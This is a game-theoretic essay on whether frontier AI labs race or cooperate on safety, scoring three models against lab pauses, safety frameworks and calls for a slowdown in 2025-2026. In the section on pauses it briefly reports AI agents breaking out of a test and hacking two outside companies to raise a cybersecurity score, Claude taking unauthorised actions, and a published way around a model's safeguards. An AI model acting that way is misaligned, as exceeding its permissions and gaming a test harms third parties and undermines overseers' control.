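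These cutoffs are high, since a hazard of 0.5 means a 39 percent chance of disaster within one period and a hazard of 1.0 means 63 percent. Labs will accept more danger before slowing down when their profits rise steeply with capability, as they do in this example. If progress were worth a tenth as much, with values of 0.2 and 0.1, the cutoffs would fall to 0.05 and 0.1.

Faster safety research lowers the cutoffs, because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less progress. At a safety speed of 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. But Fudenberg and Koh show that when danger grows steadily with distance above the threshold, even safety research that moves almost as fast as racing doesn't always eliminate the racing equilibrium.

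Whether rival labs can sustain a slower pace also depends on how far above the threshold they already are. Systems above it stay dangerous during a pause, so firms that pause give up growth and still face the hazard. With a hazard of 0.75, two level firms would wait for safety to catch up only if it took less than about 0.085 periods, or one month if a period is a year, and would otherwise keep racing. More patient firms, with a discount rate of 1.1, would wait up to about 0.31 periods, or almost four months. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to sustain if labs make it before their systems become very dangerous.

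### What if rivals can't see each other's progress?

Labs often use their best models internally before releasing them. In another version of the September game, rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys the model, after a fixed lag. Profits and danger also begin at deployment.

A firm that cheats can race throughout this lag while its rival continues to pace. The rival then discovers the cheating and races too, but it can't close the gap, because both firms are now moving at full speed. The cheat keeps the extra profit from its lead until disaster strikes. A longer lag allows a bigger lead, and beyond some length the prospect of a race no longer deters cheating. With the same values and a discount rate of 3, the longest lag at which pacing survives is:

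| Hazard per period | Longest lag, in periods | If a period is a year |
|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | 0.09 | 1 month |
| **0.75** | 0.27 | 3 months |
| **0.9** | 0.61 | 7 months |
| **1.0 or more** | No limit | No limit |

Pacing depends most on quick detection when the danger is only just high enough to make a slower pace worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the detection lag by letting an outside evaluator track their internal models.

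*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) studies firms that can't restart once they stop. In its model, danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they won't race forever once the hazard is high enough. A firm left racing alone would rather stop, since its rival can no longer overtake it. The other firm knows this, so it can safely stop first. In the September game, by contrast, a firm that slows down can speed up again, so its rival has less reason to slow down too.

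Even then, the firms stop later than they would like, because each ignores the harm its progress does to the other's profits. Suppose a firm's progress is worth 0.5 to it and lowers its rival's profits by 0.25, and the hazard rises over time. The firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.5, but both would be better off stopping at 0.25.

In the July paper, faster news of a stop can make cooperation harder when that news arrives with a delay and a firm suspects that its rival might never stop. In one example, the hazard is 1.0, the discount rate is 0.1, and each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop at all. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average to arrive, the firms can both stop on an agreed date. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 periods, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it takes less than 0.56 periods, a firm is willing to stop first.

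When news of a rival's actions arrives moderately fast, a firm is tempted to keep racing past the agreed date until it has confirmed that its rival stopped. If both firms do this, neither stops. When news arrives very fast, a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon, so it doesn't need to wait. Partial monitoring could therefore be worse than none if labs can check on each other but not quickly enough for one to risk stopping first. Little trust is enough in this example because the danger is extreme and stopping removes it completely.

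### When labs disagree about the danger

The models above assume that rivals agree on the risk, which Abraham and colleagues list among the limitations of their own model. Suppose instead that lab A puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and lab B at 15 percent, with *W* still at 10 and *d* at 90. Each lab calculates its payoffs from its own estimate, and A's payoff is listed first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
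|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −14, −5 |
| **A builds** | 5, −22 | −4.5, −13.5 |

Lab A is in a prisoner's dilemma and builds regardless of what lab B does. B would hold back if A did, so it is in an assurance game. But B can work out that A will build, so it builds too. The only equilibrium is a race in which B expects to lose 13.5. A could promise to hold back, but B would have no reason to believe it. Both would accept a rule binding them to hold back, because each prefers the payoff of 0 from mutual restraint to what it expects from the race.

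Some labs might refuse even mutual restraint. Suppose a lab puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and its loss from coming second at only 5, perhaps because the runner-up would still have a good business. It expects to gain about 1.6 from a race in which both labs build, so it prefers the race.

Disagreement on this scale is realistic. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the break-even chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a threshold that divides these researchers roughly in half. Lab leaders differ too. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent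 or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero".

Labs may also disagree about whose AI would be dangerous. If each of two labs puts the risk from its own system at 5 percent and from the other's at 15 percent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Labs may also fail to hold back because they don't know each other's estimates. Suppose B's estimate is 15 percent, and B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival's is below 10 percent, which is low enough that the rival would certainly build. B can then be at most 60 percent confident that its rival will hold back. It needs to be 63 percent confident to hold back itself, so it builds.

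This kind of doubt can also lead labs that are more worried about the danger to build. Suppose each lab knows only its own estimate of the danger and thinks its rival's is equally likely to be higher or lower. Labs with estimates below 10 percent build. A lab just above 10 percent would hold back only if it were almost certain that its rival would too, but it sees about an even chance that its rival's estimate is lower than its own, so it also builds. The same reasoning then applies to a lab at 11 percent, then to one at 12 percent, and so on up to 18.2 percent, where an even chance that the rival will hold back is enough for restraint. Even small differences of opinion can therefore raise the danger needed for restraint from 10 percent, where restraint first becomes an equilibrium, to 18.2 percent, where racing stops being risk dominant.

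### More than two labs

A lab with several rivals has to trust all of them. Suppose each of five labs thinks the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent, and one builder is enough to start the race. If its rivals decide independently, a lab needs to be about 89 percent confident that each of the four will hold back, compared with 63 percent when it has only one rival. This fits the laboratory experiments in which pairs usually sustained high effort while every large group fell to the lowest level.

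Having many firms is less of an obstacle when they get quick and reliable information about each other. In a footnote to the July paper, Fudenberg and Koh extend their result on perfect monitoring to any number of firms. When one firm stops, the others see it and can expect the rest to stop in turn, until the last firm prefers to stop as well. This fails if one firm doesn't believe in the danger and would carry on alone.

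Suppose two labs at 15 percent agree to hold back, while a third at 1 percent keeps building. If the third lab is as capable as they are, their agreement achieves nothing, and both should race. If it is a year behind, they can go slower for up to a year without losing to it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a known end date would ruin the agreement, because each lab would plan to cheat at the last moment, then at the moment before that, and so on. In an assurance game this needn't happen, because neither lab wants to cheat while the other is holding back.

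The gap between rivals also affects which of them holds back. Roussel and colleagues model two states that can either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause to make their systems as safe as possible. Pausing makes a state less likely to win, but it can still win if it was far enough ahead. Depending on how bad a catastrophe would be and how large the gap is, both states pause, both race, or they face an assurance game. In another case, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake.

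In this model, the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are almost level, as the top AI labs usually have been. A clear leader would find it easier to slow down, but it would have to watch for a rival using the slowdown to catch up.

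## Which model fits what labs have done about safety?

The three models lead to different predictions about which safety work a lab will neglect and what would make it do more. The labs' conduct in 2025 and 2026 is a rough test of those predictions.

If frontier AI is a commons problem, labs will spend too little on safety that mainly protects other people. Suppose a safety project costs a lab 3, earns it 2 from customers who want a more reliable product, and saves the public 6. The project is worth 8 in total, but the lab turns it down because it would lose 1. It would accept a project that cost 3 and earned 4 from customers, even if the public gained nothing.

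In a patent race, labs will cut safety work when a rival is close and restore it when they have a clear lead. They will keep doing safety work that helps sell the product or protects their research from rivals, since cutting it wouldn't help them win.

If the labs are in an assurance game, their safety standards should rise and fall together, and each lab should promise restraint on condition that its rivals show it too. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would not intend to keep such a promise.

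### Staff, money and computing power

Outsiders know little about how labs divide their budgets. OpenAI gave a rare figure in 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control superintelligence. According to press reports, the team never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024.

The figures for staff are better, at least at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security targets before returning to its old work. These moves began in April, according to Fortune (2026). In November, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported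 that Anthropic had since moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

These numbers show which kinds of safety work Anthropic chose to staff, but they don't measure its safety budget. The product engineers could go back, while the dozens who moved later did so indefinitely, and a count of transfers leaves out everyone who already worked on safety. A lab that cared only about winning would fund much of the same work. Paying customers care about security, reliability and privacy, and protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, stops a rival from copying the model for free as well as making it harder for criminals to misuse.

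The best evidence that labs provide too little shared safety comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. It lists what Anthropic plans to do as its models become more capable and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. For the industry as a whole, it recommends much stricter protections that would make even well-funded attackers unlikely to steal the model or get round its safeguards. That would probably require security near the fourth of RAND's five levels.

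Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", citing a collective action problem. The gap between those recommendations and the plans it has committed to is therefore its own estimate of how far those plans fall short of what society needs. Incentives may not explain the whole gap, because some of the recommended security may be beyond any company at the moment. Anthropic has started "moonshot" research projects to find out what is possible. A company also has an interest in blaming its rivals for its own shortfall.

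Outside ratings are consistent with this. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, the harm that would affect the most people. The grades depend on a panel's judgement and on what companies disclose, so a secretive lab may score worse than an open one that does the same safety work.

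Labs do give some safety work away. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside testers in its reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, 12 weeks early.

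The commons model predicts that labs will do some work of this kind, but too little, so a few examples can't refute it. Better filters also help Anthropic sell its models. By November it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, so each improvement brought it closer to selling them.

### Testing and the pace of releases

In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. According to the Financial Times, testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with some later models. The timing fits the patent race model, because OpenAI had few close rivals while testing GPT-4. By the time the reports appeared in April 2025, it was alternating with Google DeepMind at the top of Epoch AI's index.

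A shorter testing period doesn't have to mean fewer checks, because automation can do in hours what once took weeks. OpenAI's updated procedures combined automated tests with deeper reviews. But people discover some dangerous abilities only after spending a long time with a model, and automated tests may miss them.

Anthropic relaxed its testing timetable too. Its first framework required a full round of tests at least every three months, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) discloses that it had completed its latest tests three days late. The company argued that the three-month interval led staff to test often instead of thoroughly. That is plausible, though a lab that only wanted to save time could give the same reason.

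Test results have also become harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. When tests are inconclusive, a lab under pressure can more easily reach the conclusion that suits it.

Labs kept releasing models quickly in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June and had reached version 5.2 by November, though it paused some training in between. The patent race model predicts that labs hurry when they are close to one another. This is hard to test because the top labs have been close for nearly the whole period, so there is no long stretch with a clear leader for comparison.

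### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, sets out the tests and safeguards for its most dangerous systems. In April 2025 the company added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

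Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause and to OpenAI's decision to make testing for the spread of disinformation voluntary. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the document was not much of a commitment anyway, partly because OpenAI hadn't worked out what to do about its highest category of risk.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in its 2025 framework. It called frontier AI safety a global public good and warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

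Anthropic began with a firmer promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's 2023 framework committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Even then, Anthropic kept the right to revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. In February 2026 it rewrote the framework and dropped the unilateral promise. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling Time that such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

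In the new text, Anthropic says that if one lab paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It changed its promise because of what it expected rivals to do. In the assurance game, that expectation corresponds to a fall in *p*, the probability a lab assigns to its rivals' restraint.

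The current version, in force since July 2026, contains three promises about competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or that have doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **It has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon** | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
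| **It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument** | To match or exceed its rivals' safety, and to delay until it can |
| **A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when rivals are close and at least one is careless, which is when both the patent race and the assurance game predict racing. The promise to slow down with a clear lead resembles the leader's behavior in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities is only as safe as its lead allows. The promise to match careful rivals is what a lab in an assurance game would offer. Anthropic's requirement of strong evidence about every relevant rival is demanding, but in the assurance model, too, a lab with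 several rivals needs to be very confident in each.

These promises are already relevant. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic now believes AI has met its threshold for dramatically speeding up research, which also defines a highly capable model. But American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no rival will soon catch up.

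Conditional promises are weak evidence of what a lab would do. A lab that expects at least one rival to be careless loses nothing by promising to be careful if they all are. A lab in a patent race would also want permission to drop safeguards that a rival had dropped. Still, the frameworks are evidence against the simplest prisoner's dilemma, because three leading labs wrote in them that their rivals' conduct affects their own.

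### When labs slowed down

A lab's decision to give up time or revenue tells us more than a promise does. The main cases from 2026 are these:

| Date | Lab | What it did | Reason it gave, or what had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **April** | Anthropic | Withheld Claude Mythos from general release | The model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software |
| **July** | OpenAI | Paused model training | Its agents had broken out of a test and hacked two companies |
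| **August** | OpenAI | Paused some model work | Its Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks |
| **By 1 September** | Anthropic | Paused some training | Claude had taken unauthorised actions |
| **September** | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A series of security incidents |
| **November** | Anthropic | Delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks | It wanted more time to protect the weights and improve alignment |

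Some of OpenAI's pauses may overlap. The report of the September pause comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch story. OpenAI said this pause hurt its competitive position, but the account doesn't specify by how much or how long the pause lasted.

Withholding a product doesn't necessarily slow a lab's research. While Mythos was off the market, Anthropic gave up revenue, but it could still use the model internally, and rivals couldn't train models on its answers. Anthropic had released a version of Mythos by mid-June, four days before filing to go public, according to The Next Web. The restraint lasted about ten weeks at most. A lab in a patent race might also withhold a model if releasing it early would bring lawsuits or a government ban.

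The training pauses are harder to reconcile with a race, because they delay the next model. But nearly all of them followed a problem at the lab itself. Axios reported that in July OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI faced the embarrassment and legal risk, so self-interest was enough reason to stop and fix the problem.

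OpenAI's pauses did not make it lose the race either. It paused work in August after finding the risks in Astra, and GPT-6 Astra took first place in Epoch AI's index in September.

#### Did rivals follow?

The assurance model predicts that when one lab slows down, others will too. When OpenAI paused in July, Anthropic did not follow at first. In mid-August, it insisted that its safety measures were strong enough for it to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced another pause a few days later. Anthropic disclosed its own pause about two weeks after that, but only after Claude had misbehaved.

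If Anthropic was responding to OpenAI, the second announcement should have mattered more than the first, perhaps because it made OpenAI's restraint look more lasting. It is at least as likely that both labs were responding independently to similar accidents, which happened because their agents had reached similar abilities at about the same time.

Labs have matched each other much faster on less demanding measures. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. Later that day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). When Anthropic announced its six-week delay on 30 November, Altman responded within hours by calling for limits on superintelligence (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing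 Too Fast*). In its statement, OpenAI disclosed the September pause but did not match the new delay.

This supports the idea that labs may be in an assurance game over standards and a prisoner's dilemma over speed. Working with an evaluator takes some staff time, whereas a six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead. The evidence is thin, though, since it rests on two episodes and two companies.

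#### The November delay

Anthropic's six-week delay is the hardest case for all three models in their simplest form. No accident forced it, no rival had promised to match it, and Anthropic did not have a long lead. Amodei stressed that a six-week delay is "very substantial" among labs so close together (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

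In Gan's model, a month's delay costs a lab 2.75 percent of its expected value before counting any gain in safety, so six weeks would cost nearly 4 percent. Yet Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought that a safer company was worth more, or that Anthropic was doing well enough to wait. They may also have been reacting to rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. We can't separate these causes using one morning's trading, but it gives no sign that investors expected the delay to be expensive.

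Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on better ones. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Anthropic is thus willing to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter of the time it would accept under a common rule. A lab in a strict prisoner's dilemma wouldn't wait at all without such a rule, while Anthropic could start with the full 60 days if it didn't care what its rivals did.

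Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", which ad hoc decisions can't provide. Rivals can't rely on restraint they can't foresee or check, so even sincere pauses may do little to build the trust that an assurance game requires.

### Other reasons to be careful

Labs have reasons for safety that have nothing to do with their rivals' speed.

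Customers give labs the most obvious reason to invest in safety, since a business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts wants one that follows instructions. But Askell and colleagues point out that buyers can't easily judge the safety of a complex system, just as airline passengers can't inspect a plane's software. Customers will therefore reward a lab for avoiding faults they can see, such as leaked data or broken code, but give it less reason to prevent a rare disaster that nobody has experienced. As in the commons model, labs then spend too much of their safety budgets on things that customers notice.

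Liability can make a lab pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. It works best for harms that are moderate in size and easy to trace, such as the July hacks. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law but says it isn't enough on its own. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that a lab's incentives would still differ from society's.

Governments have also put direct pressure on labs. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, Lawfare reported in October 2026. The government was worried about a published method of getting round Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor,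 already known weaknesses. Altman said in September that shifting attention to safety would have a downside, but he thought it worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

When a law raises every lab's standards at once, the result can look like an assurance game from outside, even if no lab trusts another. Labs also influence governments. GovAI notes that the labs' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported the two state laws. Because a careful lab can turn its own practice into a rule for its rivals, it has a reason to go first that none of the three models includes.

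#### What staff want

Frontier labs compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top". Rivalry raises safety in such a race because being careful helps a lab hire the people it needs to win.

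His account is first-hand, but he has a motive to believe it. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of the practice's importance. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and so encourages others to race. Staff pressure also doesn't always keep critics at a lab. Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, some because they thought it had pushed the industry towards AI that improves itself.

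Labs may also be careful because the people who run them care about others. In Gan's model, a little concern is enough to change the result. At full speed, a selfish lab gains about as much from a month's delay as it loses. If it also counted a quarter of the benefit to each of its two rivals, its gain would be half as large again, and it would slow down even if its rivals didn't. Concern for the public would add more. The November delay therefore doesn't show that the contest for the prize is weak, since a lab could be under strong pressure to win and still choose to lose some ground.

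### Why don't all labs behave alike?

In most of the models, the labs are identical, so in equilibrium they make the same choice. But the July 2025 grades ranged from C+ to D among five American labs or their parent companies. In November 2026, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models. A day later, Anthropic announced its delay and asked for a legal limit on self-improvement.

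An assurance game between two equal labs can't explain this, because a careful lab that faces a fast one does better by speeding up. The model can still fail if the labs disagree about how dangerous AI is. In the earlier example, one lab put the danger at 5 percent and the other at 15 percent, but both raced because the more worried lab knew the other would.

Beliefs about danger don't predict conduct well. Amodei and Elon Musk have both given high estimates of the danger, yet Anthropic had the best grade in July 2025 and Musk's xAI had one of the worst. A lab's position in the race may be a better guide. Neither xAI nor Meta has led Epoch AI's index since the start of 2025, and Stafford and colleagues found that a competitor just out of contention may be the most tempted to cut corners. But a lab with more money can afford both better models and more safety staff, so wealth alone could explain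 the grades.

Each added difference between labs makes a model more realistic but harder to test. If each lab has its own beliefs, budget and values, any of the three models could reproduce almost any ranking. A fair test would have to take these inputs from evidence collected before the conduct the model is meant to explain.

### Scoring the models

| Model | Prediction | What the labs did | Score |
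|---|---|---|---|
| **Commons problem** | Labs provide too little safety that benefits everyone | Anthropic's firm plans fall short of what it recommends for the industry, and no lab earned a good grade for preventing catastrophe | Good, but without budgets to confirm it |
| **Commons problem, as a prisoner's dilemma** | A lab ignores its rivals' restraint and shows none alone | Labs matched each other on evaluators, and Anthropic delayed training alone | Poor |
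| **Patent race** | Labs cut safety when rivals are close | OpenAI shortened its reviews as rivals caught up, but both leading labs paused training in a close race | Mixed |
| **Patent race** | Labs protect safety work that sells or guards secrets | Anthropic moved many staff to security, reliability and privacy | Good, from one lab |
| **Assurance game** | Standards rise and fall together | Labs quickly matched a cheap measure but not a six-week delay | Mixed |
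| **Assurance game** | Promises depend on rivals | Three labs wrote such conditions into their frameworks | Good, but promises are cheap |

Researchers could better judge which model fits if labs published more records. The most useful would show how much staff time and computing power each lab devotes to safety every quarter, divided between work that protects its customers and secrets and work that protects everyone. The commons model would gain support if the second kind stayed small whatever rivals did, and the patent race model would gain support if it shrank whenever a rival caught up. Labs could also publish the number of days between the end of training and release, which would let researchers compare testing times with the size of the lead on each date.

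OpenAI's clause offers another test, because the company has promised to announce any use of it. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard after a rival did, and restored it when the rival restored its own, that would be much better evidence of conditional cooperation than the clause itself.

To tell whether a lab is responding to a rival or to news that affects every lab, researchers need an event that slows only one lab, such as a court order or a failed delivery of chips. If the other labs then slowed by about as much, that would support the assurance game, since the other two models predict that they would slow only slightly, if at all. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 came close to such an event. But Lawfare reports that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so its restraint can't show how it would have responded to Anthropic's absence alone.

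## Do the labs' calls for a joint slowdown mean they would keep to one?

In 2026 the heads of the leading labs called several times for AI to advance more slowly. Each call went further than the last, but the labs never agreed on a speed.

On 20 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a slightly slower pace might help society prepare, though it would take coordination that is hard to arrange. Hassabis thought human-level AI was five to ten years away. Amodei expected it in one or two years but said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline. The moderator told him he could just slow down. According to dig.watch's transcript, *The Day After AGI* (2026), Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. Neither man offered to slow his own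 company, but Amodei said that if the United States stopped selling chips to those adversaries, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that they could work it out.

Anthropic made a conditional offer in *When AI builds itself* on 4 June. It said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that it expected to do so itself if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic did not offer to pause alone, arguing that this would only change which lab was in front. Quartz reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told CNN he had a gas pedal but no brake.

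On 28 July, employees of several labs published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point, as Nolan (2026) stresses in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. akrolsmir's first-day copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed.

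Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, though OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz cites a count in which the signatories made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, and notes that xAI was missing. He also quotes Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI, who thought the wording far too mild for a technology that might destroy civilisation.

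On 12 September, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that labs had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), he wanted outside evaluators at every lab, common safety standards among democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic would bring in evaluators whatever its rivals did.

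Altman agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Hassabis also supported a slower pace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already gone further than his company. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs had shared safety standards.

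### What a promise to slow down reveals

A lab in an assurance game would make an offer like Anthropic's in June, but a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would support a common rule just as warmly. In both games, the labs do better when both are Careful than when both are Fast. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, a lab would break the rule if it could do so unnoticed. The calls suggest that the labs prefer a joint slowdown to a race, since a lab that expected to win and saw little danger would want no rule at all. They don't show whether any of the labs would keep to a slower pace without enforcement.

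In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that promises can be uninformative even in an assurance game. A lab in that game might plan to go Fast because it doubts that its rival will trust it. With the payoffs used earlier, it still gains by persuading the rival to be Careful, getting 3 instead of 2, so it will promise to be Careful itself. A lab that really plans to be Careful makes the same promise, because it gets 4 instead of 1 if the rival is Careful too. The rival therefore learns nothing from the promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab that plans to go Fast gains even more from a Careful rival, getting 4 instead of 2.

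Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that bind nobody and don't directly change anyone's payoffs. Such statements can still help in an assurance game, where a lab does best to keep a promise that its rival believes. Two labs that both know they are in that game can therefore use promises to reach the better equilibrium. But in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, pledges did little to help players who, like the labs, didn't know where the danger began.

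Asking for a law is riskier for a lab than making a promise, because the government might pass the law. But that risk was small in September. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI. A lab that wanted to look responsible could ask him for a legal limit on the pace of AI development with little fear of getting one.

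### Actions that would reveal more

Suppose lab B has the assurance-game payoffs, so it will be Careful if it thinks lab A is more than 50 percent likely to be Careful too. B doesn't know whether A shares its payoffs or has those of the prisoner's dilemma. It thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A shares its payoffs, so it goes Fast. If A signs a statement that either kind of lab would sign, B's estimate stays at 40 percent.

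Now suppose A lets inspectors in, and B believes that nine in ten sincere labs would do this but only two in ten racers would. The chance that A is sincere and accepts inspection is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the chance that it is a racer and accepts is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. B raises its estimate that A is sincere from 40 percent to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 75 percent, and slows down.

Inspection is a costly signal, an action worth taking mainly for a lab that means what it says. A fee alone couldn't separate sincere labs from racers, because with these payoffs B's trust raises either kind of lab from 2 to 4. A sincere lab gains because both labs become Careful, and a racer gains because it can go Fast against a Careful rival. Both would pay a fee of 1 to be trusted, and neither would pay 3. Inspection can separate them because the inspectors would catch the racer, and B would then go Fast as well.

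The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could provide this kind of evidence, but only if they looked at how fast the labs were moving. Berkowitz describes their job as checking safety procedures and reporting incidents, and a lab could do well on both while racing. The evaluators would reveal more if they measured how much computing power each lab used for capability research and told the other labs.

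A lab could also stop using its best model for research. Willison (2026) quotes a proposal by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard that the lab with the top model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should be able to. Howard opposes slowing down, but argued that anyone who wants a slowdown should accept this, because the frontier by definition would stop advancing. The frontier could still advance, though, if the second-placed lab used the leader's model to overtake it. But a leader determined to stay in front would never agree to the proposal, so agreeing would be strong evidence that it meant its call for a slowdown. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research is a much milder version.

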